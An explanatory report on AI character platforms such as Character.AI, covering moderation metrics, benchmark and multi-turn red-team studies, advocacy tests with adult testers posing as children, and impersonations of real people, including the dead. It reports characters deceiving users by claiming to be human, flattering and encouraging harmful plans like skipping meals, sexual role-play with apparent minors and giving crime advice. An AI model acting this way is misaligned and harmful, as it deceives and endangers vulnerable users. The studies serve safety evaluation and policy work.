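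Missed cases are harder to measure. In the example above, the filter missed 100 replies among the roughly 989,000 it let through, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 of them to find one. Companies can save time by sampling more heavily from replies that the filter almost blocked, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Either way, someone has to read private conversations, which is a good reason to remove names first and limit who sees them.

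To estimate how many removals were wrong, reviewers would recheck a random sample of blocked replies and deleted characters. Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute, because many people never appeal and some platforms may not let them. Removal counts by category can also be misread. JanitorAI's rules allow moderators to remove a character under "Minor Content" because its age is vague or contradictory, so that category's count would include characters who were not clearly children.

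Companies should measure response times from the first report to the final decision and give separate figures for urgent categories such as self-harm. An average would hide the slowest cases, so they should also publish how long the slowest 5% took. Character.AI's Safety Center gives no timelines for reviewing reports, according to ConductAtlas. In the few known cases, journalists got quicker results than researchers. The company deleted imitations of Megan Garcia's dead son soon after Futurism asked about them, while the character that Kieserman and colleagues reported was still on the platform months later.

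## How characters behave when tested

Character platforms don't publish how often their characters give harmful replies, so outsiders have to talk to the characters to find out. Wei and colleagues did this with 200 characters on each of 16 platforms and presented the results in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

### How the benchmark worked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to different systems to compare their answers. Wei and colleagues took 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a published benchmark with 16 categories of unsafe request, including fraud, defamation, illegal activities, privacy and toxic content. They used only questions labeled "attack enhanced", which are harder to answer safely than the rest.

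On each platform, the team chose 100 of the most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default list. They shuffled the 5,000 questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular character. Then they reshuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters. That makes 10,000 questions per platform and 160,000 in total, but only 50 for any one character.

The team asked each character 50 questions, opening a new chat for each one so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They asked each question twice in a row, because some platforms cut long answers short and some characters give the same first reply to anything. The MD-Judge classifier then rated the two replies together. The team didn't penalize unsafe answers to the adult content questions if the platform allowed the character to produce adult content.

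To check the classifier, the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand. MD-Judge agreed with them on 85.2%. Its precision was 0.853 and its recall 0.884. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score here is 0.868, where 1 would be perfect. These figures imply that the researchers judged about 276 of the 500 answers unsafe, and MD-Judge about 286. MD-Judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so its errors probably shifted the averages by only a couple of points. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, agreed with MD-Judge on 92.1% of all the answers.

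### What the benchmark found

On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, averaged 17.7% on the same questions. LoveScape was the safest platform, at just under 39%, and Joyland the least safe, at about 80%. Every general-purpose model gave unsafe answers to fewer than 25% of the questions.

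The gap between the platforms and general models was especially wide for unfair representation (stereotypes and bias) and false beliefs. General models gave almost no unsafe answers in those categories, while the typical platform gave them about 60% of the time. The platforms gave unsafe answers most often, around 80% of the time, in the categories of security threats, manipulation and illegal activities.

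The filters for adult content also performed poorly. Characters that weren't supposed to produce it gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about it. Toxic replies to questions about something else made up 7.7% of the platforms' unsafe answers, compared with 3.2% for the general models.

When the platforms answered safely, they seldom did so by refusing. JanitorAI had the highest refusal rate of the platforms at 28%, compared with 40% for Microsoft's Phi-4, the highest of the general models. Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms may refuse less to keep users engaged. But two Llama models refused less than 10% of the time and still scored well on safety, so a system can answer safely without refusing.

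The method also undercounts refusals by characters. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", or if the platform blocked or withdrew it. If Silas answered a request for help with a burglary by saying, "Not on my rock. Out," he would have refused without using any phrase on the list.

### Why characters on the same platform differ

Fifty questions is a small test for one character. If a character's true unsafe response rate is 65%, the standard error of its measured rate is

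√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or about 6.7 percentage points. Its score would fall between roughly 52% and 78% in 95 out of 100 such tests. One character at 58% and another at 72% might therefore be equally safe. The platform averages are much steadier because they rest on 10,000 questions each.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the characters' scores varied more than chance would explain. If all the characters on a platform were equally safe, their scores would follow a binomial distribution, the pattern produced by repeated tosses of the same biased coin. The scores on all 16 platforms differed significantly from that pattern. As a check, the team divided general models' answers into 100 imaginary "characters", and those scores did follow the binomial pattern.

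A language model then labelled each character's traits from its public profile, and the researchers agreed with the labels for 96 of 100 characters they checked. To compare characters across platforms, they subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores.

| Trait | Less safe than the platform's average | Safer than the platform's average |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Villains, gang members, sex workers and adult content creators: more than 15 points | Conventional professions and figures of authority |
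| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about 13 points | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about 10 points |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: 8 points; illicit lover: 7 points | Acquaintance: 5 points; friend: 4 points |
| Attitude to the user | Dislikes the user: 5 points | Likes the user: 2 points |
| Age | No group stood out | Children: 10 points |

Race made almost no difference, and men, women and non-binary characters had similar scores. Many of the other links are unsurprising, since a language model told to play a cruel gangster will tend to write what a cruel gangster would say. The researchers were more concerned that such characters also gave usable advice on real crimes, which isn't necessary for playing a villain convincingly.

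On every platform with an adult mode for sexual role-play, characters in that mode were more likely to give unsafe answers, even with the adult content questions excluded. The difference was statistically significant on five platforms. The platform's training or prompts for that mode may weaken other protections, or creators may write harsher characters for it.

Popular characters had higher unsafe response rates than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was significant on eight and reached about 10 percentage points. Wei and colleagues see a possible commercial obstacle to stricter safety measures, which could make popular characters less appealing. But Kieserman and colleagues had found more romance, violence and unequal power among Character.AI's popular characters than among random ones, so differences in subject matter could explain much of the gap.

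All of these are correlations. A direct test would be to copy one character many times, change a single trait in some copies, and ask them all the same questions. Kieserman and colleagues did something similar when they gave copies of a character conflicting ages.

### Predicting which characters are less safe

Wei and colleagues also trained software to identify the less safe characters from their traits, popularity and adult mode. The best version had an F1 score of 0.81. Software would get that score if, for example, it flagged 100 characters, was right about 81 of them and missed 19 others that it should have flagged.

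A platform could use such a tool to warn creators as they write, or to choose which characters its moderators read first. It would probably do worse in practice than in the study. The team labelled characters "unsafer" if they were more than one standard deviation above the average and "safer" if they were below the average, and left out the ones in between, which a platform would also have to classify. The tool was also worse at predicting particular kinds of harm, with F1 scores from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats.

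The researchers published their questions, the characters' answers and the information about each character on Zenodo, an open research archive. Other teams can therefore judge the answers again, with a different judge or a stricter definition of harm, without having to question the characters again.

### What an unsafe response rate of 65% means

The figure does not mean that 65% of what characters normally say is unsafe. It is the failure rate on difficult questions that most users rarely ask. The rate in ordinary use depends on two things:

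unsafe share of all replies = Σ (share of messages of each kind × unsafe rate for that kind)

If one message in 1,000 resembles a benchmark question, 65% of the replies to those messages are unsafe, and every other reply is safe, then about 65 in 100,000 replies would be unsafe. A platform that sends 100 million replies a day would send about 65,000 unsafe ones. The benchmark estimates the unsafe rate for difficult questions, but only the company's records can show how often users ask them.

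The comparison with general models also has weaknesses. The platforms' models were playing characters, while the general models answered without a persona, so the gap combines the effects of the creator's text, the platform's training and its filters. The team could have partly separated these effects by giving GPT-4o the same public descriptions and questions.

Asking each question twice may also have raised the platforms' measured rates of unsafe answers. If a character answered unsafely 40% of the time and its two replies were independent, at least one would be unsafe 64% of the time. The two replies will usually be similar, so the real effect is smaller, and Wei and colleagues expected it to be minimal. It isn't clear whether the general models also had two chances to fail.

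All ten general models are now old, and the platforms have probably changed their models since the test, so neither average is a reliable guide to today's products. The ranking of platforms may have changed even more, since one new model can change every character on a site.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content isn't always bad in fiction, where a "world of only 'good' or inoffensive characters would lack depth". The benchmark can't distinguish a villain's menacing speech, which the user may have wanted, from a bigoted claim that the user takes seriously. This objection is strongest for toxic content and weakest for harmful instructions, because a workable method of fraud is just as useful when a fictional character explains it.

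The researchers also list their use of a single benchmark as a limitation and suggest testing longer conversations. These would be closer to how most people use the platforms than a single question about crime in a new chat.

### Longer conversations

Three studies from 2026 examined conversations that continued over many messages. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested live apps. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Her* instead used characters that the researchers wrote or rebuilt and ran on other companies' models.

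| Study | What played the character | Who played the user | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Lomidze | Replika and Character.AI | A language model imitating nine people at risk | Up to 15 turns per scenario, after 40 introductory exchanges |
| Liao and colleagues | Ten general-purpose models | A language model told to press for harmful replies | One, three, five or seven turns |
| *Beyond Her* | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 102 adults | Daily chats for seven days |

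Only Juneja and Lomidze's study tested a platform's own models and filters. The other two studies can show how a model behaves when it plays a companion, but not how Character.AI behaves.

### Simulated users on Replika and Character.AI

Juneja and Lomidze wrote nine imaginary users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist helped select the descriptions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users.

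Each user first got to know the companion, then went through scenarios such as hiding an eating disorder or asking for help with a budget. A second program checked each user message before it was sent and triggered a new version if the message was out of character. GPT-5 then labelled the companion's replies as harmful or not.

The team ran most of its analysis on Replika, where 15.2% of 1,674 replies were harmful. The 1,674 replies include about 360 from the introductory chats. If none of those were harmful, about 19% of replies in the risky scenarios were.

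On Character.AI, the same procedure produced 1,586 exchanges, and 35.7% of the replies were harmful. The team used two neutral characters, a boyfriend and an arranged girlfriend, and deliberately avoided those with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend", so a creator openly advertising an abusive partner can't explain the result.

The characters usually did harm by agreeing with users. When a user announced a dangerous plan and Character.AI's character replied supportively, 60.3% of the replies were harmful. Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies and set a boundary in only 1.4%. In one case it praised a user's self-awareness and promised to help her stick to a plan not to eat the next day. A filter that looks for hostile or explicit language could easily miss such a reply because the wording is kind.

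Replika's failure rate depended heavily on the subject. It gave no harmful replies in the four scenarios about anxiety, but 62.5% of its replies were harmful when users with eating disorders planned extreme exercise to make up for a meal. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only about 32 replies in two conversations. Replies within a conversation also influence one another, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent replies.

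GPT-5's labels are another weak point. They matched human labels for 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges, but if about 15% of the replies in that sample were harmful, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have matched about 85%. Precision and recall would be more informative than accuracy. The labelling instructions also defined "harm" broadly enough to include a companion merely failing to question a harmful belief.

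The study is still good evidence that Character.AI's protections failed repeatedly in conversations with apparently vulnerable people. It is weaker evidence that Character.AI is more than twice as harmful as Replika, because two characters can't represent a platform with millions, especially since Wei and colleagues found real differences between characters on the same site.

### Tests on other companies' models

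Liao and colleagues created 1,300 situations, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation, control and infidelity. Each situation had a user, a companion designed to suit that user and a scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash was instructed to play the users and provoke the harmful behaviour. The model playing the companion saw only its character description and the conversation, and was not told about the test. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, and its judgements closely matched those of human judges.

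| Length of conversation | Conversations with unsafe behaviour, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| One turn | 9.8% |
| Three turns | 19.7% |
| Five turns | 25.1% |
| Seven turns | 28.1% |

In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, the first unsafe reply came after the opening reply, so a one-reply test would have missed it.

The rise doesn't prove that a model becomes less careful as it talks, because a longer conversation also gives it more opportunities to fail. With an independent 9.8% chance of failure at each turn, 51% of seven-turn conversations would become unsafe, far more than Liao and colleagues found. Many companions evidently withstood the pressure throughout. The simulated users may also have behaved differently when they had only one message to provoke a failure. In the seven-turn conversations, only about 4.6% of companions failed on the first turn.

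The models behind this average differed greatly. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 5.4% of conversations and the open model Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. Qwen3-32B was also one of the general models that Wei and colleagues tested, all of which gave unsafe answers to fewer than 25% of single questions. The two tests used different questions and judges, but the results suggest that a model that does fairly well as an assistant can do much worse as a companion under pressure.

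That matters because character platforms build on open models. Character.AI has used Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of the model Liao and colleagues tested, though the platform added its own tuning and filters.

Good general safety also didn't guarantee good behaviour in a relationship. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall unsafe rate, at 3.8% across all four lengths, but it was unsafe in 27% of the conversations about infidelity. Common safety tests focus on topics such as weapons and hate speech, so a developer might miss this weakness.

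Liao and colleagues used the unsafe conversations to train a filter called CompanionGuard. On held-out examples from the same simulations, its F1 score averaged 0.68 across the 13 kinds of harm plus safe replies, compared with 0.37 for the best existing filter they tested. It scored only 0.24 at recognising disregard for the user. It did worse on conversations from real companion apps, but still better than the filter it was built from.

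*Beyond Her* is the only one of the three studies with human users. The researchers collected descriptions of 500 popular Character.AI characters from an outside directory, used GPT-5 to fill in missing details and put the characters on a website of their own. The participants were adults in Australia who had used such services before. Over a week, they had 17,305 exchanges with the characters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged exchanges with possible problems, and two of the researchers checked them.

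| Type of flagged exchange | Share of all exchanges |
|---|---|
| Violence | 9.6% |
| Harassment | 6.7% |
| Self-harm | 0.4% |
| Sexual content | 0.1% |
| Hate | under 0.1% |

About 17% of exchanges were flagged, but a flagged exchange was not necessarily harmful. In one violent example, a participant described a gory victory in a fantasy battle and the character cheered, but the participant's mood did not get worse. Participants with low levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety had the highest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. A platform that used flags to identify users at risk would therefore have focused on the least vulnerable group.

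The characters usually went along with violence and harassment but declined explicit sexual requests, often with a joke. A less restricted model might have accepted those requests. Participants also knew researchers were recording their chats, which may have discouraged them from making them. The 0.1% figure for sexual content is therefore a poor guide to commercial platforms.

Tests of live platforms are hard to repeat. Simulations are easier to repeat because another team can run the same characters on the same version of a model, if the developer still offers it.

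### Hand tests by advocacy groups

Advocacy groups usually test platforms by having people chat with the characters and record what happens. In 2025, ParentsTogether Action, an American campaign group for families, tested Character.AI with another group, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children, said in the chats that they were children, and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours.

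The testers recorded 669 harmful replies, an average of about one every four and a half minutes. They counted each reply once, no matter how many harmful sentences it contained.

| Type of harm | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

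In the sexual category, adult characters flirted with the supposed children or acted out sexual scenes with them. Some told the child to hide the relationship from their parents. Other characters, including some that played celebrities, insisted they were human. Others advised a child on how to secretly stop taking prescribed medication.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped the groups define the categories. ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so readers can judge the replies in context. Full transcripts are much better than a list of shocking quotations, which could have come from a handful of conversations.

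The test is strong evidence that Character.AI's protections for minors did not work reliably at the time. A platform should almost never produce sexual role-play with a user who has said they are 12 or 13, even if that user encourages it, so a few clear failures are enough to show a problem. The testers found nearly 300.

This research doesn't show how often ordinary children had such conversations, because the researchers were looking for danger and chose both the characters and what to say to them. A teenager who asks a dragon character for help with a quest might chat for 50 hours without seeing anything similar. But a lonely 13-year-old might steer a conversation much as the testers did, and some young users on Discord had complained of uninvited sexual advances.

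The rate per hour is also hard to compare with other results because it depends on how fast people type. If the characters sent one reply a minute, 669 harmful replies in 50 hours would be 22% of all replies. At two a minute, it would be 11%. Counting every reply in the transcripts would give the actual percentage, but only for the characters and conversations that the testers chose.

The testers also had no comparison group. They could have repeated the conversations from adult accounts, which would have shown whether Character.AI's extra protections for minors made any difference. Comparisons between products, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2026 comparison of how chatbots handle violence, can also help if the testers use the same script with each chatbot and count every reply.

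Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors a few months after the ParentsTogether test, so the results no longer describe what the company officially offers children. They may still describe what a child sees after entering a false date of birth that the age checks miss. A new test could measure this by sending the same messages from accounts registered with adult birth dates, while also mentioning school, parents and a thirteenth birthday.

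## Characters based on real people

Some of the characters that ParentsTogether Action tested in 2025 imitated living people, including the American football player Patrick Mahomes. When an adult tester posing as a 15-year-old said his mother thought the Mahomes character was an AI, the character replied, "lol tell her to stop watching so much CNN then."

A user had made that character. According to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, anyone can create a Character.AI character based on a real person, and users can also talk to characters by voice call. The questions this raises depend on who the person is.

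| Person portrayed | What the creator typically uses | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity or politician | A name and a photograph, sometimes a voice sample | The celebrity, and users who believe they are talking to the celebrity |
| Private individual | A name, a photograph and facts the creator knows personally or found on social media | The person portrayed |
| Someone who has died | A name, a photograph and facts from an obituary or news reports | The family |
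| Criminal or crime victim | A name, news photographs and accounts of the crime | Survivors and victims' families |

One person can belong to several of these groups. Jennifer Ann Crecente was a private individual until her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006, and 18 years later her father found a character based on her on Character.AI.

### What a creator needs

A creator may need only a name and a one-line greeting to make a character based on a celebrity. The language model's training text probably included thousands of pages about Taylor Swift, for example, so a character based on her can mention her songs and tours. The training text includes little or nothing about most private people, so the creator has to supply the facts.

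Imitating a particular person convincingly takes much more. In *Who are you?* (2026), researchers built a system to impersonate the study's lead author in live chat, using an archive of his messages, a personality test, his own analysis of his writing style and an autobiography. For each reply, the system searched the archive for relevant messages and added them to the model's prompt.

Some start-ups use similar private material to simulate people who have died. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes simulations made for family and friends from emails, photographs and voice recordings. On a character platform, a stranger can make a cruder simulation using a photograph from a news story.

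A crude imitation can still cause distress. Jennifer's profile described her as a video game journalist, although she died while she was still in high school. In The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), her father said that software may have written the biography and made this error because her uncle founded a video game news site. He objected to the use of her name whether or not the details were right.

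### Celebrities and politicians

Two years after Character.AI was founded, Fortune (2023) described a "profusion of impersonators" on the platform. The figure closest to a published count comes from Lee and Joseph, who found 2.2 billion interactions with characters involving real people in data they finished collecting in January 2025. K-pop singers accounted for about 1.5 billion of these, celebrities (many of them YouTubers) for 578 million, and athletes for roughly 250 million.

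That total measures use, not the number of characters, and is likely too low. The program took at most five characters from each creator, and the analysis covered only greetings in English. The total also appears to leave out a separate category for music, and the researchers had no category for politicians. But it could include some characters that only mention a singer, because the method looked for names in both the character's name and its greeting.

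The method could hardly have found private individuals, because it excluded any name that appeared in 25 or fewer greetings, and very few private people would have more than 25 characters based on them.

Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (August 2025) describes dozens of celebrity characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including versions of Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Over several weeks of testing, the characters often insisted they were the real stars, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. Some produced realistic pictures of the women in lingerie. A character based on a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

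Users had made many of these characters, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. These and her fictional characters had together received more than 10 million interactions. Meta's spokesman said her characters were for product testing. Meta deleted about a dozen celebrity characters shortly before Reuters published its report.

A few days later, ParentsTogether Action published its tests of Character.AI. Characters based on the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan made romantic advances to testers who posed as children. Some of the celebrity characters also imitated the stars' voices, according to Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025), a summary of *The Washington Post*'s coverage. Character.AI removed the characters.

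Such characters can harm the celebrities they imitate. Strangers may associate a celebrity with sexual messages to children that the celebrity never sent. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, told Reuters that fans might become attached to a chatbot that claims to be a star, and that stalkers already threaten performers' safety.

Users can be misled even when a character doesn't use a celebrity's name. Earlier that August, Reuters had reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems. A Meta chatbot had given him a New York address and asked him to come, and he had a fatal fall during the journey. The chatbot was a variant of a persona Meta had created with the influencer Kendall Jenner.

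Characters on Character.AI were still claiming to be human in November 2026. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked an Oscar Wilde character whether it was human, and it replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Another character on the platform also told Phillips that it was human. Few people would believe this of Wilde, who died in 1900, but a user might well believe it from a character based on a living singer. Two conversations can't show how often characters make the claim.

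Creators also use public figures in stories about real allegations. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, found at least six Character.AI characters built to role-play "Diddy parties", a reference to allegations of sexual abuse against the musician Sean Combs. Users had started more than 600,000 chats with them. Such characters may dramatize unproven allegations, and they make entertainment out of what the accusers say happened to them.

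### Private individuals

Blake and colleagues found that some teenagers on Character.AI had recreated friends, teachers and family members. A boy nervous about asking a classmate to a dance might practise on a character with her name. He might also use it for sexual role-play, or publish it so that others at their school can do the same.

The classmate may never find out, because the boy can keep the character private or unlisted. Even if he makes it public, he can hide its definition, so she might find the character but not see what he wrote about her.

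Nearly all the cases journalists have reported involve people who had already been in the news, probably because of how people look for such characters. A reporter can search for a murdered teenager whose story was on television, but has no reason to search for an unknown 16-year-old in Ohio. The lack of news stories about characters based on unknown people is therefore only weak evidence that such characters are rare.

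### The dead and the victims of crime

Drew Crecente, Jennifer's father, runs a nonprofit organisation against teen dating violence in her name. On October 2, 2024, a Google alert he had set up to track mentions of her led him to a Character.AI profile with her full name and yearbook photograph. Users had started at least 69 chats with the character, according to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024).

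Later that month, *The Telegraph* found characters based on two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly took her own life at 14 after seeing suicide-related material online, and two teenagers murdered Brianna, 16, in 2023. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024) reports that the Molly character used her photograph and a slightly misspelled version of her name. The character told users it was an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". A user had also made a character of Brianna's mother, Esther Ghey, who is alive.

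Character.AI deleted the Molly Russell chatbots after being notified of them, according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. The Molly Rose Foundation, which Molly's family and friends set up, called the chatbots an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation".

In March 2025, Megan Garcia found a character based on her son, Sewell Setzer III, on the platform she was suing over his death. Her lawyers then searched the app and found several more. They said the characters used his picture, tried to imitate his personality and offered calls that imitated his voice (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*).

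Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* that four users had made at least four characters based on the boy, who had died. Some mocked him. One creator called a character a "tribute", but its profile turned his death into a game in which the user might "free him". The software had also added its usual conversation starters, such as asking which superpower he would choose.

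In these cases, the creator's intention is a poor guide to the harm. A user who makes a tribute may feel sympathy, but Garcia still came across a character based on her dead son, offering to chat with strangers. She told Harrison Dupré that the mocking characters traumatised her "all over again".

Harrison Dupré also recalls that Futurism found characters based on children killed in the shootings at Sandy Hook, Columbine and Robb Elementary School in Uvalde. Character.AI removed only some of them after reporters flagged them. Characters based on the killers were still easy to find in March 2026, when Futurism reported that one used a selfie taken by the Uvalde killer. Those characters mainly harm survivors and bereaved families, whatever rights the killers might have in their own names.

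### Why such characters are hard to detect

Character.AI said in October 2024 and again in March 2025 that it used standard and custom blocklists to stop characters based on real people. It made the second statement after users had created several characters of Sewell Setzer. His name should have been among the easiest for the company to anticipate, because his mother's widely reported lawsuit had begun five months earlier.

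A blocklist works best for rare names. Few people would notice if Character.AI blocked every character called Setzer. Blocking a common name is harder, because many real and fictional people may share it, and some creators want to make characters of themselves.

Creators can also misspell a name to get around a block. A platform that blocks "Anna Reed" and any name one letter different will catch "Ana Reed", but it will also block ordinary names such as "Anna Reid", "Anne Reed" and "Hanna Reed". A looser match would block even more unrelated characters.

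After removing a character, a platform can save a digital fingerprint of its picture and block anyone who uploads the picture again. This wouldn't stop a creator from using a different photograph of the same person. Face recognition might, but the platform would then have to collect facial data on people who had never used it, including children.

Satire is difficult for a different reason. Software can easily find a president's name, but it cannot reliably judge whether the character mocks the president or tries to pass as the president.

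Private people are the hardest to protect because they don't appear on any list. A moderator might read, "Anna Reed, 16, sits behind you in chemistry," and have no way of knowing whether Anna exists, since many fictional characters on the platform also go to school. If the creator doesn't say that she is real, the company will probably find out only from Anna or someone who knows her.

### The platforms' rules

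Character.AI's terms forbid users to "impersonate any person or entity", according to the BBC. Read literally, this would rule out most of the real-person characters that Lee and Joseph counted. But in 2024 the platform had imitations of Elon Musk and the rapper Nicki Minaj. When The Washington Post asked about such characters, a spokesperson said the company investigated reports of impersonation and removed characters that broke its terms. In 2025 the company described its policy as a ban on impersonating public figures without their consent.

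Either many celebrity characters broke the rules and stayed online, or Character.AI did not count every imitation as impersonation. The ban is worded too briefly for a creator to tell which is true.

Meta prohibits "direct impersonation", but its spokesman told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found some with no such label. The label also poorly described how the characters behaved. For example, a "parody" Taylor Swift invited a tester to her home for a romantic encounter.

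User-made characters of real people had caused trouble for Meta before. Language Log's *New AI Pal problems* reports that NBC News found two dozen characters on Instagram whose names included Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Adolf Hitler, along with religious and fictional figures.

For someone like Jennifer Crecente, JanitorAI's ban on characters based on real crimes and their victims is much clearer than Character.AI's rule, although a moderator still has to recognise her. The ban is also so broad that, read literally, it would exclude a character based on Anne Frank, which a history teacher might reasonably want to use.

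### How someone without an account gets a character removed

Drew Crecente, who had no Character.AI account, used the company's customer support form to ask it to remove the character of his daughter. He also asked it to keep its data about the creator and to stop anyone from making another character of her. He received an automated reply with a case number.

Drew's brother, Brian, a journalist with almost 31,000 followers on X, posted about the character that morning. Business Insider reports that the company replied to Brian an hour and a half later, saying it had removed the character. *AI company allowed user to generate interactive character* quotes a statement to Thalen in which the company promised to consider "whether further action is warranted". Drew told Business Insider that he had heard nothing more from the company, and that other families might not have a relative who was a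 journalist.

| Person imitated | How the character came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Ann Crecente | Her father's Google alert, October 2024 | Character.AI removed it the same day, after her uncle's public post |
| Molly Russell, Brianna Ghey and Esther Ghey | *The Telegraph*'s investigation, October 2024 | Character.AI removed the characters when notified |
| Sewell Setzer III | His mother and her lawyers, March 2025 | Character.AI removed the characters after lawyers and reporters contacted it |
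| Taylor Swift and other celebrities | Reuters' tests of Meta's platforms, August 2025 | Meta removed about a dozen characters before publication |
| Timothée Chalamet, Chappell Roan and Patrick Mahomes | Advocacy groups' tests, September 2025 | Character.AI removed the characters |

Each removal followed attention from a journalist, a lawyer or a campaign group. The companies may respond mainly to publicity, or they may handle many ordinary requests that never reach the news.

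The companies could settle this by publishing how many requests they received from non-users, what share they granted and how long they took to handle them. No platform appears to have published those figures, or the number of characters it removed for impersonating real people. Even eSafety's figures on confirmed user reports covered only pornography, child abuse material and self-harm.

Someone in Crecente's position should save the character's web address, the creator's username and screenshots before complaining, because the page may disappear. His request that the company keep the creator's data was also sensible, since a family has to identify the creator before suing them. Suing the company may be possible too. Futurism's *GHAST IN THE MACHINE* notes that Character.AI's terms required users to settle disputes through arbitration but did not appear to mention distress to non-users.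 Someone who never accepted the terms would have a good argument that they don't apply.

### What existing law offers

In the United States, publicity rights come from state law and let people control the commercial use of their identity. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's law prohibits using someone's name or likeness "for commercial advantage". The law has an exception for entirely new work, but he doubted that Meta's celebrity characters qualified.

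If Taylor Swift sued over a character based on her, she could cite the large fees that companies pay to use her image as evidence of damages. A chemistry teacher could also sue in California, but the law's minimum damages are only $750, far less than a lawyer would cost.

In some US states, publicity rights continue after a person's death, for 70 years in California and 50 in Texas. Both states require the person's identity to have commercial value, so a film star's estate can use these laws much more easily than the parents of a murdered student can. England has no general publicity right for the living or the dead.

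Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. If a character based on a real teacher falsely tells users that the teacher hits pupils, the teacher might have a claim. The platform would probably argue that users understood the chat as fiction. The teacher would also have to learn what the character had said in other people's private conversations. In the United States and England, nobody can sue for defaming a dead person.

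Data protection law offers a more practical option in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where people can ask a company to erase their personal data even if they have no account with it. The company must normally reply within a month. The law has exceptions for journalism and artistic expression, which a satirist might use. Data protection rights generally belong only to the living, so Esther Ghey could have used them for the character based on her but not for the one based on her daughter.

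American platforms also have a defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it covers replies that a platform's own model generates. The law doesn't protect platforms from intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity rights count as intellectual property.

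### The NO FAKES Act and Denmark's proposal

The NO FAKES Act would resolve some of this uncertainty by creating a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Because the right would be federal, Section 230 should not protect platforms from claims under it. Platforms would also have to remove fake images that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

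The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on June 18, 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a cosponsor, said it would protect "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). She tried to get it through the full Senate on September 30, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

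The bill might not help many of the people described here. It protects a person's voice and visual likeness against AI-generated copies. Jennifer Crecente's character consisted of her name, a real photograph and written text, which may not count as a copy of either. The bill would apply much more clearly to the imitation of Sewell Setzer's voice.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, through an amendment to its copyright law that was planned to take effect on March 31, 2026. The draft would let anyone object to the publication of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. Unlike California's rule, it doesn't depend on commercial value, so a bereaved parent could use it as easily as a film star's estate. The draft exempts parody and satire. Like the American bill, it seems to offer little protection against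 text-only characters.

### Why Disney was in a stronger position

Companies have had clearer remedies for the use of their fictional characters than people have had for the use of their identities. Fortune counted 20 versions of Mickey Mouse on Character.AI in 2023. In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, and Character.AI removed many of them.

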